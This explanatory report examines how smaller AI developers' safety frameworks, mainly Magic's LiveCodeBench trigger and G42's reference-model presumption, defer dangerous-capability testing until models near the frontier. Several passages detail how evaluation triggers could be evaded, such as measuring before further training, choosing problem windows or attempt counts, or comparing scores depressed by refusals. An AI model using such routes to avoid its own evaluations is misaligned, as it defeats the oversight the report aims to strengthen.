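# Frontier-proximity triggers in smaller AI developers' safety frameworks

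## What a frontier-proximity trigger is and how to judge one

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy for testing its models for severe risks and responding if a test goes badly. These risks are mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a government-backed expert review. The first framework appeared in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that researches the dangers of advanced models.

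Some of the twelve build the most capable general-purpose models of the day, a level known as the frontier. Others are followers, whose best models are less capable. A follower's framework may contain a frontier-proximity trigger, a clause that brings safety duties, such as the expensive part of the testing, into force only when the developer's model comes near a stated level of general capability or near other developers' models. Until then, the company can train and sell models without running those tests and still comply with its policy.

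### What the companies promised in Seoul

Many of the frameworks stem from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Britain and South Korea announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024 that 16 companies had agreed to them. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Cohere, G42 and Naver among the 16. MLex (2025) reported that Magic, Nvidia and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined on 7 February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

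Each of the original signatories promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The full text, archived online as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. Under the first, companies assess the risks of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They then set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how they will stay below them. Most companies have written these as capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. In the extreme case, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The later paragraphs cover assigning staff and resources, reporting publicly on progress,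 and explaining what part outsiders play in checking this work.

All of this is voluntary, and eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Magic, G42, Naver and Cohere had published theirs.

The companies' duties beyond publishing depend on how the commitments define frontier AI. The definition, near the end of the text, covers highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The next sentence limits every reference to AI models in the commitments to frontier models. A company whose best model trails the leaders can therefore argue that the duties to assess, to set thresholds and to halt do not yet apply to anything it makes.

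The Seoul definition is harder for a follower to meet than the one in the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), a paper for the previous summit at Bletchley Park. The earlier definition was nearly the same but referred to "today's most advanced models". A reader could take "today's" to fix the standard at the level of late 2023, which a follower would reach sooner or later. The Seoul text omits "today's", so the standard rises whenever a leading laboratory improves on its best model.

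The wording permits the follower's reading, but some obligations remain under it. The promise to publish a framework applies to the organisation, whatever its models can do. A company also cannot know that a model falls short of the frontier without measuring it, so even on the narrowest reading it has to run some comparison before each release. But the signatories never agreed on which comparison to use, and the text specifies no benchmark, no margin and no person responsible for deciding whether a model counts as frontier.

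### What a dangerous-capability evaluation involves

Companies want the clause because the comparison takes much less work than the testing it postpones. A public benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers. Software gives the problems to the model and scores its answers, and one engineer can usually run it. For example, ProtocolQA is a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures on which human experts score 79%.

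A dangerous-capability evaluation addresses the harder question of whether a model could give serious help with, or itself carry out, something such as a biological or cyber attack, which a multiple-choice score cannot settle. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, an example draft for developers behind the frontier, describes tests that can. For biological and chemical weapons, the developer recruits people with technical training but no expertise in the field and gives them harmless tasks that require the same skills as weapons work. Some of them work with the model's help and the rest without it, and the difference in their results is the model's "uplift". For cyberattacks, the model itself tries to find or exploit software vulnerabilities, on tasks as hard as those that leading experts can complete.

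The next step is elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may fail a test that it could pass, and a thief who stole its weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) could train the refusals away. So the testers first have to fine-tune a copy of the model to attempt even harmful tasks. They also connect it to tools and try different prompts and software scaffolds, in which several copies may work together. Under METR's draft, a task counts as beyond the model only if the model still fails after the kind of effort that a malicious actor with the weights might make. The developer writes up the results with a forecast of how they will change as it trains larger models, and submits the report to a committee and an outside organisation for a final decision. It repeats this process at least every six months, and for any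 model trained with four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) of the last one tested.

METR gives no prices, but the inputs give a fair idea of the costs. The benchmark needs an engineer and some computing time, while the evaluation needs biologists, security specialists, trial participants, a specially trained copy of the model and outside reviewers. These needs are very little smaller for a small company. An uplift trial, for example, needs as many participants to detect a given effect at a firm of fifty people as at one of five thousand, so the evaluation is a far greater financial burden for the smaller firm.

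### Four followers and three kinds of trigger

Magic trains models to build an AI software engineer, according to the investor Sequoia Capital. G42, a technology group based in the United Arab Emirates, published its framework on 6 February 2025, according to Aletihad's *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025). G42 states on its website that it wrote the document with METR and SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management.

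Naver, the South Korean internet company behind the HyperCLOVA X language models, sorted AI systems into tiers in the framework it posted in English (Naver, 2024). It dropped the tiers in its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), released in July 2026. Cohere sells language models to businesses, which often run them on their own servers. Its February 2025 framework (Cohere, 2025) concentrates on harms such as discriminatory outputs, insecure code and malware, and has no trigger. Cohere was open about this choice in the accompanying announcement, describing itself as "not focused on speculative risks" (Cohere, 2025).

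METR's survey noted that some companies that had not yet trained and deployed frontier models had committed to intensive dangerous-capability evaluations only after their models approach frontier performance. People tend to group these four companies because of that observation, but METR's examples were Magic, G42 and Microsoft, not Naver or Cohere. Microsoft, which is not a small developer, runs a lighter test at least every six months on the models its framework covers and reserves the deeper assessment for those that show frontier capabilities.

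Leading laboratories also skip some tests. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which METR quotes, a model needs no further testing if it is not "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. But Anthropic is comparing the new model with one it has tested itself, and six months' worth of accumulated improvements triggers a new assessment whatever the scores. A smaller developer with a frontier-proximity trigger compares its model with a public score or another company's model, and may never have run a full evaluation of its own.

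Triggers differ in what the developer compares its model with:

- A fixed trigger is set at a score that does not move as the frontier advances. Magic's is 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.
- A relative trigger is set by distance from whatever the frontier is at the time. A company might promise, say, to begin testing once its model comes within five points of the best public model on a named benchmark.
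- A reference-model trigger exempts a model while it scores below an outside model already found to be under a capability threshold. G42 uses this kind.

On the follower's reading, the Seoul definition of frontier AI is a relative trigger with a margin of zero, so the duties begin when the company has fully caught up.

### The case for deferral

A small developer has few people who can run a serious evaluation, and they are often the same people who would otherwise secure the model weights or fix the failures that customers encounter every day. If Cohere's engineers spend a quarter on a bioweapons trial, they lose that time for other safety work, such as reducing insecure code, which the company rates as a likely harm in the settings where its models are used.

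The trial may also teach them very little. If another laboratory has tested a stronger model with thorough elicitation and found that it gives novices no meaningful help with a weapon, a weaker general-purpose model will very probably give none either. Under METR's draft framework, a developer can sometimes use this kind of inference to show that a model lacks a capability, by comparing its general abilities with those of a model that others have already evaluated. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a menu of practices for the leading developers, likewise describes responsible capability scaling as not designed for less capable systems. This practice, the core of a frontier safety framework, ties safeguards to what a model can do.

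It seems right to infer that a model is below the threshold when it is well behind a stronger model that was thoroughly tested and found to be below it. The inference depends on that test result. Being weaker than a model that is itself near the threshold is much less reassuring, and OpenAI reported that its deep research system, before safeguards, was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The inference also assumes that dangerous skills rise and fall with general ones. Heavy training on biological data can break that link, and under METR's draft, any model trained this way goes straight to the intensive tests, however poor its general scores.

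The case therefore supports delay only under certain conditions, and it does not justify doing nothing in the meantime. METR's draft has the developer run cheap benchmarks in biology, cyber offence and AI research from the first day.

### Five checks

A clause's wording often makes it hard to tell whether it meets those conditions. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to determine whether a company had kept them. Readers can find most of the vagueness in a trigger by asking five questions.

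1. What does the clause defer? It may be only the intensive evaluations, or it may be the safeguards, the security measures and even the work of designing the tests. A company that has put off designing its tests will have nothing to run on the day it needs them.

2. What does the company measure, and against which reference? A usable answer gives the benchmark, its version, the score and the amount of elicitation, because the same model can score quite differently with one attempt per problem than with the most common answer out of 32. If the reference is another company's model, the clause should identify that model, or at least make clear how to choose it.

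3. Who measures, and who could contradict them? In most cases the developer runs the benchmark on its own unreleased model, and nobody else can. METR's draft has the company publish its scores with each model release and go over them with an outside auditor every three to six months. Without something of the kind, "we are still below the line" is a statement that outsiders have to take on trust.

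4. What must happen when the trigger fires? Running tests, writing tests, holding back a release and stopping training are very different obligations, and a clause with no deadline can amount to none of them. In METR's draft the stricter measures take effect immediately, and the company halts frontier development if it cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the evaluation that its security matches the model's capabilities.

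5. Can the company rewrite the clause, or outlast it? A voluntary policy is the company's to change, and the Seoul text allows for that: signatories may alter their approach as the science develops, provided they say so publicly and give their reasons. So it matters whether old versions stay online, who has to approve a change, and whether the company may raise the score just as its model is about to reach it. Outlasting takes no rewriting at all. If the line moves ahead as fast as the company does, the clause can stay in force for years without ever requiring a test.

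## Magic: a fixed score on a coding benchmark

Magic published its AGI Readiness Policy in 2024, before it joined the Seoul commitments. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.) The policy's main passages, which METR quotes in its survey, name four dangers: cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, AI systems that fund copies of themselves through cybercrime, and possibly help with biological weapons. For each, Magic sketches how capable a model would have to be to need strong protections. A model would reach the cyber level, for instance, if it made finding new software vulnerabilities ten times cheaper for a malicious expert.

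Magic had not yet written detailed tests for any of this. It promised to write them once its models reached a fixed score on a coding benchmark.

### Two triggers and what they postpone

The policy contains a relative trigger and a fixed one, which is the 50% score on LiveCodeBench. When a Magic model exceeds that score at the end of a training run, the company must add a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations and its planned safeguards to the policy. It must do this before any "substantial further model development" and before it releases such a model to the public. If adequate evaluations do not exist by then, Magic must halt development until they do.

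Under the relative trigger, before Magic publicly deploys a model that exceeds "the current frontier of coding performance", it must test the model for dangerous capabilities and make sure its protections are sufficient. Read literally, this trigger does not cover a model that only equals the best existing coding model, or a stronger one that Magic uses only internally.

So Magic put off designing the tests as well as running them. That would normally be a serious fault, but the halt clause largely makes up for it by including a penalty, which few clauses of this kind do. If Magic starts writing its evaluations late, its training stops until they are ready, so the company has a good commercial reason to start early.

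The penalty is loosely worded, though. Magic decides what counts as "adequate" evaluations and "substantial" development, and a short multiple-choice biology quiz might count as adequate. The halt also ends when the evaluations are ready, which could be before anyone has run them. In the quoted passages, only the deployment trigger requires Magic to run them. Presumably the finished set of evaluations would come with a schedule, but Magic left that to a later version of the policy.

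Magic also defers some of its security work, promising to strengthen the protection of its model weights "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient in one of the four dangerous areas. The best evidence of that would come from the evaluations it has yet to write. A model could therefore become worth stealing before the company had a formal reason to guard it more closely. Magic acknowledges in the policy that most of its other safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, work only while the weights stay in its possession.

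### How LiveCodeBench works

Older coding benchmarks had been on the web for years, so models' training data often included the questions and answers. Naman Jain and colleagues released LiveCodeBench in March 2024 to address this problem. It collects problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and records the date each one appeared.

In the main part of the benchmark, the model reads a problem and writes a program to solve it. Software then runs the program on test inputs that the model has not seen. The model gets credit only if the program gives the right output for every input, and its score is the percentage of problems it solves.

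The dates allow a fairer test, because a tester can score a model only on problems published after its training data ends, which it cannot have memorised. Jain and colleagues found that a DeepSeek coding model did far worse on LeetCode problems that appeared after its training data ended than on earlier ones. The team keeps adding problems and releases the collection in numbered versions. Version 1 had 400 problems, the last from March 2024, while version 6 had 1,055 and ran to April 2025.

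This design is good for comparing models at a given time but awkward for a fixed trigger, because "50% on LiveCodeBench" does not refer to any one test. A tester has to choose a version and a date range, and the problems in one range may be harder than those in another. The passages METR quotes specify neither the version nor the date range.

They do not specify the number of attempts either. The usual measure, pass@1, is the model's success rate with one attempt at each problem. Other measures allow several attempts and count a problem as solved if any of them works. Suppose a model always solves 40 problems out of 100, has a one-in-ten chance on each of another 20, and never solves the other 40. Its expected score with one attempt is 42%. With ten attempts, it has about a 65% chance of solving each of the 20 uncertain problems, and its expected score rises to 53%. The same model is therefore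 below Magic's threshold with one attempt and above it with ten.

The phrase "at the end of a training run" leaves a bigger gap, because developers train models in stages. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, produces a base model. Further training teaches the base model to follow instructions and reason through problems. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported a LiveCodeBench score of about 19% for the base version of its V3 model in December 2024. A month later it reported 65.9% for R1, which it had made from the same base model. The test setups differed somewhat, but most of the improvement came from the further training. A company that measured only at the end of pretraining could stay under 50% with a model that was a few weeks' work away from 65%.

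METR found commitments to full elicitation in seven of the twelve frameworks, but not in Magic's. The omission matters more for a trigger than for an ordinary benchmark result, because a low score on a trigger saves the company work.

### How other models passed 50%

METR's template for pre-frontier developers records a score of 48.8% for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet on problems from April and May 2024, with one attempt per problem. Anthropic released that model in June 2024, when it was among the best in the world at programming. Magic's threshold was therefore just above the frontier at the time.

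The score of 48.8% was just below the 50% threshold. Those two months account for about 110 of the benchmark's problems, so the score represents roughly 54 solved, and a model would have needed 56 to exceed 50%. A score could easily move by five points depending on which problems happened to appear in the contests, so a gap of two problems means very little. Magic's intention still seems clear. A company whose model passed 50% in mid-2024 would have had one of the strongest coding models anywhere, and could no longer have learned much about the dangers from its rivals' test results.

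Other developers' models passed the threshold within months. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering, and DeepSeek later reported a score of 53.8% for it. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model that scored 53.1% and could run on a good gaming computer. In April 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-4B, which is less than a third of that size and runs on an ordinary laptop, and reported a score of 54.2%. By June 2026 Microsoft was reporting 87.7% for a reasoning model that uses 35 billion of its trillion parameters at a time.

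| Model | Problems used | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original | April–May 2024 | 48.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 update | August 2024–January 2025 | 38.9% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | August 2024–January 2025 | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter R1 model | August 2024–January 2025 | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | August 2024–January 2025 | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning switched on | Version 5 | 54.2% |
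| Claude Opus 4, extended reasoning switched off | August 2024–May 2025 | 47.4% |
| Kimi K2 | August 2024–May 2025 | 53.7% |
| Microsoft reasoning model, June 2026 | Version 6 | 87.7% |

The two Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores show how much the window matters. The October 2024 update was better at programming than the original, yet DeepSeek reported a score for it that was almost ten points lower, on later problems. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, reported a score below 50% for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model in mid-2025, with extended reasoning switched off. Under a careless reading of Magic's clause, a company could have built Opus 4 and tested it in that setting without triggering the clause's evaluation requirement.

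### How the triggers came apart

In mid-2024 the two triggers were at almost the same level. A model that solved a couple more problems than Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have both passed 50% and exceeded the frontier of coding performance, so it hardly mattered that Magic had attached different duties to each trigger.

They have since moved far apart. A Magic model that scored 55% today would be more than 30 points behind the Microsoft model, which is not the strongest available. Because Magic's model would have passed 50%, the company would need to have its evaluations written, or stop development until it did. But the deployment trigger would not require Magic to run them, because the model would be far behind the frontier. Magic could therefore comply with the wording of both clauses without ever running the evaluations it had written.

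The fixed trigger has in effect become stricter over time. Magic meant it to apply to a leading model, and it now applies to models small enough to run on a laptop. This is useful if the concern is developers behind the frontier, since Magic cannot escape the duty by pointing to how far ahead the leaders are. But Magic could fairly object that a model scoring 55% in late 2026 poses little danger of the sort the policy describes, because stronger open-weight models have been available for almost two years.

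Magic anticipated that complaint and reserved the right to raise the threshold if public evidence emerged that models beyond it could "freely proliferate" without significant catastrophic risk. The policy also lets Magic change the benchmarks, without requiring such evidence. The board of directors must approve either change, with input from outside advisers on security and AI safety. This is better than letting the engineers or the chief executive decide, but the advisers have no veto and Magic does not promise to publish their advice. METR still quoted the threshold as 50% in its December 2025 survey.

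Raising the score would be reasonable if Magic used some other early test in its place. LiveCodeBench was never a good guide to all four dangers, because programming skill has an obvious connection with cyberattacks and AI research but much less with growing a virus. METR's template uses LiveCodeBench only as a warning sign for automated AI research.

### Who reads the score

Magic's engineers run the benchmarks, "potentially in collaboration with external advisers". If they see evidence that a model has passed a threshold, they must immediately tell the company's leadership and the board. A designated staff member also reports to the board every quarter on the models' current scores and on progress in carrying out the policy.

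This internal reporting is quite good. The board hears about the scores four times a year whether or not anything has happened, so a model gradually approaching 50% should not surprise it. The people with the most technical knowledge have a clear duty to speak up, but their project stops if the evaluations are not ready, and they choose the window, the number of attempts and the stage of training at which to measure. An honest engineer in a hurry could make all of these choices in the company's favour without feeling they had done anything improper.

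Outsiders are much less able to tell whether a trigger has fired. The passages METR quotes contain no promise to publish the scores or to announce that a trigger has fired. Outsiders also can't run the benchmark themselves, because the 50% trigger applies at the end of training, before any release.

Magic also uses private coding benchmarks with their own thresholds, and engineers have the same duty to report when a model passes one. Private problems cannot leak into training data, and they can resemble the software work Magic cares about more closely than contest puzzles do. Their thresholds can also make Magic act sooner than the public one would. But nobody outside the company can tell how hard the problems are or whether a model has passed, so the private benchmarks give outsiders no reason to believe that Magic's models are still below those thresholds.

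### Magic's models since 2024

Magic's early work was mostly about memory. In August 2024, Magic's *100M Token Context Windows* introduced models that could take in up to 100 million tokens, or fragments of words, at once. The Decoder reported that Magic was already working on a larger model than LTM-2-mini, the one it had just shown. On the same day, Vahdat's *Magic partners with Google Cloud to train frontier-scale LLMs* (2024) announced a partnership to build models as large as those leading laboratories train.

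Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, a research update published on 8 September 2026, reports that the company trained a small model in late 2024, but that its first attempts at larger pretraining runs "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways". Magic went back to fix the foundations, then made dozens of changes to the model's design, training method and data. These difficulties may well have kept Magic's score below 50% for some time after other companies had passed that mark.

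In its 2026 results, Magic reports that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about one-fiftieth of the computing power, for roughly $0.5 million. It then scaled up tenfold, for about $4 million, and beat every publicly available open base model it tested. The measure was bits per byte, the average amount of information a model needs to predict each byte of unseen text. Lower is better. On private code, Magic's largest model scored 0.194, against 0.202 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.205 for Kimi K2. It led by wider margins on recent research papers and worked solutions to mathematics problems.

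A finished version of Magic's base model would very probably score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, although there is no known public announcement that a Magic model has done so, and no formula for converting bits per byte into a LiveCodeBench score. Kimi K2 scored 53.7% after instruction training, and Magic's base model predicts code better than Kimi K2's does. Alibaba passed 50% with a model of 4 billion parameters, while Magic writes of scaling to a trillion. Magic's model would fall short only if its further training were unusually poor.

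The deployment trigger is harder to judge. Magic compared its model with open-weight ones because outsiders cannot access the base versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT. Most of its headline figures also measure efficiency, meaning how much computing power a model needs to reach a given level. A richer company with a less efficient method can still train a stronger model by spending far more on computing power, and Magic says it does not yet have the 100,000 chips that a big laboratory might use. So the results do not establish that Magic has exceeded the frontier of coding performance. In any case, the deployment trigger applies only to public releases, and the September post is a research update that does not launch a product.

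The 50% trigger is the one that should matter now. Magic describes its goal as building "the best model for coding and autonomous AI R&D", and believes its methods are sufficient to automate AI research. Its policy lists a model that can effectively replace high-level machine learning researchers as one of four dangers that call for strong protections, so Magic will cross one of its own danger levels if its business plan succeeds.

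After describing the largest run, Magic adds in the post, "Of course, we won't stop scaling there." Under the policy, once a model passes 50%, Magic may not carry out substantial further development until its evaluations are in place. Magic may have written the evaluations but not published them. It may consider that a base model has not reached "the end of a training run", or it may have changed the threshold since METR's survey. It may also not have applied the clause.

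It is not clear from the public record which of these is true. Magic's policy commits it to publishing full details of its safeguards by the time it has fully implemented the policy, and METR's December 2025 survey still described this as a promise. There are no known published results of dangerous-capability tests on a Magic model. A single LiveCodeBench score for the largest 2026 model after further training, published with the version, dates and number of attempts, would provide most of the evidence needed to tell whether the halt clause ought to be in force. Producing it would take one engineer an afternoon.

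## G42: weaker than an outside model already tested

Magic put off testing until its models reached a certain score. G42 promised to start immediately with inexpensive benchmarks and run expensive tests only if the benchmark results were inconclusive. The reference-model trigger in this procedure can allow G42 to skip the expensive tests.

METR quotes the framework's two capability thresholds. A model reaches the biological threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory biology to develop a biological weapon, or help design a new weapon with much more potential for damage. It reaches the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that cause critical damage. G42's PR Newswire announcement also mentions thresholds for "autonomous decision-making risks", but G42's website lists autonomous operation only as a possible future addition.

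### The procedure

G42 starts with preliminary evaluations, using public benchmarks and some of its own. It then compares its model with another organisation's. If the G42 model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks, and the outside model "has been evaluated to be definitively below the capability threshold", G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. If the preliminary results cannot rule out the capability, G42 runs in-depth evaluations with elicitation. It may also test in Arabic or Hindi if it built the model for one of those languages.

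The clause therefore defers only the in-depth evaluations, which is much less than Magic defers.

Someone must have tested and cleared the outside model, but it does not have to be near the frontier. Suppose the best model in the world scores 90% on a biology benchmark, and its developer cannot rule out that it would help a novice build a weapon. The strongest cleared model scores 60%. A G42 model that scores 70% is twenty points behind the frontier, so a relative trigger might well exempt it. It gets no presumption under G42's clause, because no cleared model scores higher.

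G42 may presume its model safe whenever it scores lower on the benchmark than at least one cleared model, so the trigger is effectively the highest score among cleared models. That threshold rises when somebody clears a stronger model, but not when a laboratory releases a frontier model that nobody can clear.

A strength of G42's clause is that it doesn't let the company use a careless competitor's model as a comparison until somebody has cleared that model. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies could collectively weaken standards by measuring risk against their competitors. They wrote their assessment at SaferAI, one of the organisations that helped G42 with its framework.

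The wording still leaves G42 a lot of choice. It does not specify which benchmarks are relevant, whether the model must score lower on all of them or only on average, or who must have evaluated the outside model. A developer's one-line assurance about its own product might therefore be enough. The presumption also depends only on the public benchmarks. If a model scored low on those but gave an alarming result in an in-house test, it would be presumed safe under one sentence of the framework and need in-depth evaluation under the next. The cautious reading is that the alarming result takes precedence, since evidence can normally overturn a presumption, but G42 does not say so.

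### What the presumption assumes

G42 presumes that its model is below the danger threshold if it scores lower on the benchmark than an outside model that is below the threshold. This would be valid if a lower-scoring model were never more dangerous than a higher-scoring one, but no benchmark is that good. If two models with the same score can differ in danger, the outside model has to be below the threshold by at least the largest such difference. The requirement that the outside model be "definitively" below the threshold ought to guarantee this margin, but G42 gives no figure for it.

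The outside evaluation also has to be sound and address the same threshold. Anthropic's lower threshold for biological and similar weapons concerns significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. A model that can't help them is unlikely to help someone with only introductory biology enough, so if Anthropic found that a model fell below this threshold, the result would also apply to the first half of G42's biological threshold. G42 would need further evidence for the second half, on designing new weapons, which Anthropic covers under a separate, higher threshold.

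Finally, the testers have to try equally hard to elicit both models' capabilities. Suppose a G42 model can answer 70% of the questions on a biology benchmark but refuses a fifth of them because they sound dangerous. If the refusals are spread evenly and count as wrong answers, it scores 56%. An outside model that scored 62% with its refusals trained away would look stronger, even though it is weaker. G42 promises elicitation for its in-depth evaluations but does not clearly promise it for the preliminary ones. The presumption may therefore rest on a score obtained with little elicitation, and it then exempts G42 from the in-depth evaluations that would have included more.

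### Two invented cases

Suppose an outside laboratory runs an uplift trial with 400 novices, half of whom use its model. Of the 200 with the model, 52 finish the task, compared with 50 of the 200 without it. With groups this large, the result makes a true benefit of more than about ten percentage points unlikely. With only 40 people in each group, a similar result would not have ruled out a benefit of twenty points and should not be called definitive. The model also fails to help experts design anything new, so the laboratory clears it.

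G42 then compares two of its own models with this one on two public benchmarks of 200 questions each. It first removes the refusals from all three models and gives them the same tools.

| Invented model | Laboratory protocols | Virus troubleshooting | Novices who finish with its help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside model, cleared | 62% | 38% | 52 of 200 |
| G42 general-purpose model | 47% | 24% | No trial |
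| The same model after training on biological data | 58% | 36% | 92 of 200, if anyone ran the trial |

The presumption holds for the general-purpose model. It is about fifteen points behind on both benchmarks, roughly three times the standard error of the difference, so the gap is unlikely to be due to luck with the questions. Nothing in its training suggests that it would be unusually good at biology for its score. An uplift trial would be expensive for G42 and would almost certainly find no uplift.

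After further training on virology papers and laboratory records, the same model scores 58% and 36%. Both scores are still lower than the outside model's, so the wording of the clause allows G42 to presume the model safe. But the gaps are now smaller than one standard error. The training has also taught the model to diagnose failed experiments from messy descriptions, a skill that novices need and neither multiple-choice test measures. In a trial, 92 of 200 novices would have finished, but the clause does not require the trial, so G42 would not learn this.

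METR's draft avoids this by sending any such model straight to intensive tests. G42's clause has no such exception, although G42 acknowledges in its framework that biological design tools (specialised models for designing proteins and other molecules) need new safety measures. The gap could matter because G42's health company, M42, works on evaluating clinical language models, and medical training could plausibly make a model better at biology than its general scores suggest.

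### Which outside models still qualify

In 2024, leading developers were still clearing their best models, so a follower had many cleared models to compare its own with. That changed in 2025. In February, OpenAI warned that deep research, before safeguards, was close to giving novices meaningful help. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Anthropic treats a model as above a threshold if it cannot show that the model is far enough below it, and it did so with Opus 4, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). In July, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

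Anthropic and OpenAI had not shown that Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent were dangerous, but they could not rule it out. Neither model therefore counts as "definitively below" the capability threshold, so G42 cannot presume that its own model is below the threshold just because it scores lower than one of them.

Later models are even harder to declare safe. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation, tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with the filters on biological content switched off. The model beat every human expert's score on SecureBio's tests of expert-level knowledge. Its results on longer tasks that it carried out itself were strong but less conclusive. High scores on a knowledge test do not prove that a model could guide a novice through laboratory work, but they make it very difficult to rule that out.

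The best remaining candidate may be gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. OpenAI first fine-tuned a copy on biological data to see how dangerous somebody else could make it, and reported that even this version stayed below its "High" threshold. This elicitation was about as thorough as anyone could expect. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a survey of what developers test, also records a Google DeepMind result below the "alert threshold", an early-warning level that the company monitors in its tests of weapons-related capabilities.

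OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model from April 2025, is a harder case. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, reports in *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* that it was one of four models to outperform human experts on a benchmark of biology protocols. OpenAI had placed o4-mini below the High threshold, but had also repeated its warning that its models were close to reaching it. If G42 accepted o4-mini as a reference, a G42 model could outperform human experts on the same benchmark and still skip the in-depth tests. o4-mini does not qualify on a fair reading of "definitively", but G42 makes that judgement itself and has not promised to publish it.

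The cyber threshold has a similar problem. The UK's AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that in 2025 it tested the first model that could complete cyber tasks that normally require more than ten years of human experience. In early 2024, models completed apprentice-level tasks only about 10% of the time. A model cleared in 2024 is probably too weak to exempt much of what a follower builds now, and the strongest recent models are unlikely to be cleared.

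The strongest models in the pool are therefore about as capable as the best models that developers could still clear in 2025. That limit rises only if somebody thoroughly tests a stronger model and clears it. Leading laboratories have little reason to do this for a follower's benefit, although they sometimes do it before publishing a model's weights. G42 could commission the test itself, but that would cost about as much as testing its own model. How long G42 can rely on the presumption depends on how quickly its models approach the limit.

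### When a model reaches a threshold

G42 has four levels of safeguards for products and four for the security of model weights. At level 1, it adds no safeguards for catastrophic risks. Both current thresholds require level 2, and G42 intends to have those safeguards in place before a model reaches either threshold, according to Stelling and colleagues.

At level 2, even a determined user should not be able to reliably extract weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks. G42's listed measures include real-time monitoring, prompt filtering and detection of unusual behaviour. The model's weights should be secure enough that theft is highly unlikely, even by state-sponsored groups. G42 must restrict deployment if it cannot achieve the necessary product safeguards, and pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot achieve the necessary security. These consequences are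 firm and well matched to the problems, because restricting deployment limits access to a product that users can misuse, and pausing development stops G42 from adding value to weights it cannot protect.

The higher levels are much less finished. G42 promises to update the framework with a more advanced threshold (requiring level 3 safeguards, for example) once a model reaches an existing one, but it gives no deadline for the update. Its descriptions of security levels 3 and 4 are nearly identical, since both require resistance to concerted theft attempts with state support.

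The presumption matters most for models whose weights G42 wants to publish. If the presumption is wrong for a model on G42's own servers, the company can add filters or withdraw the product, but it can do neither once the weights are public. In its summary, G42 mentions open-source release only at security level 1.

### Who applies the clause

The framework gives oversight to a Frontier AI Governance Board with four members: the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. They routinely review G42's most capable models for compliance and investigate reported breaches. They also propose changes to the framework, which other executives on the group's Executive Leadership Committee approve. Magic, by contrast, requires its board of directors to approve a change to its threshold, with outside advice.

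The announcement named Andrew Jackson first among the board's four members. Jackson was also chief executive of Inception, the G42 company behind the Jais family of Arabic language models and the group's safety evaluation suite. He therefore oversaw the tests while running a business that would have to delay its products if the tests went badly. This is a good reason to want an outsider to review the choice of reference model, though it is not evidence of bad faith.

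G42's framework commits it to an annual external review of whether the document is adequate, while its announcement promised external reviews "to ensure compliance". Compliance reviews are more useful here because only they would check whether G42 had compared its model with one that somebody had actually cleared. A reviewer of the document could find the clause sensible without checking this.

### The record since February 2025

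G42 planned to introduce the framework in three phases. The first six months were for governance, basic security and defining capabilities, and the next six were for red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring. The third phase, continuous improvement, covers everything after February 2026. G42 also promised annual transparency reports.

The first, G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, came out in October 2025, in the middle of the second phase. By then the board had apparently become a Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee, whose members G42 does not name. Much of the committee's work is approving sensitive uses of AI before deployment. This is worthwhile, but how a customer will use a model is a separate question from how much the model could help a terrorist. Still, independent teams test models that G42 classes as high-risk or frontier, and a project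 does not proceed if a committee finds the risk too high and the developers cannot reduce it.

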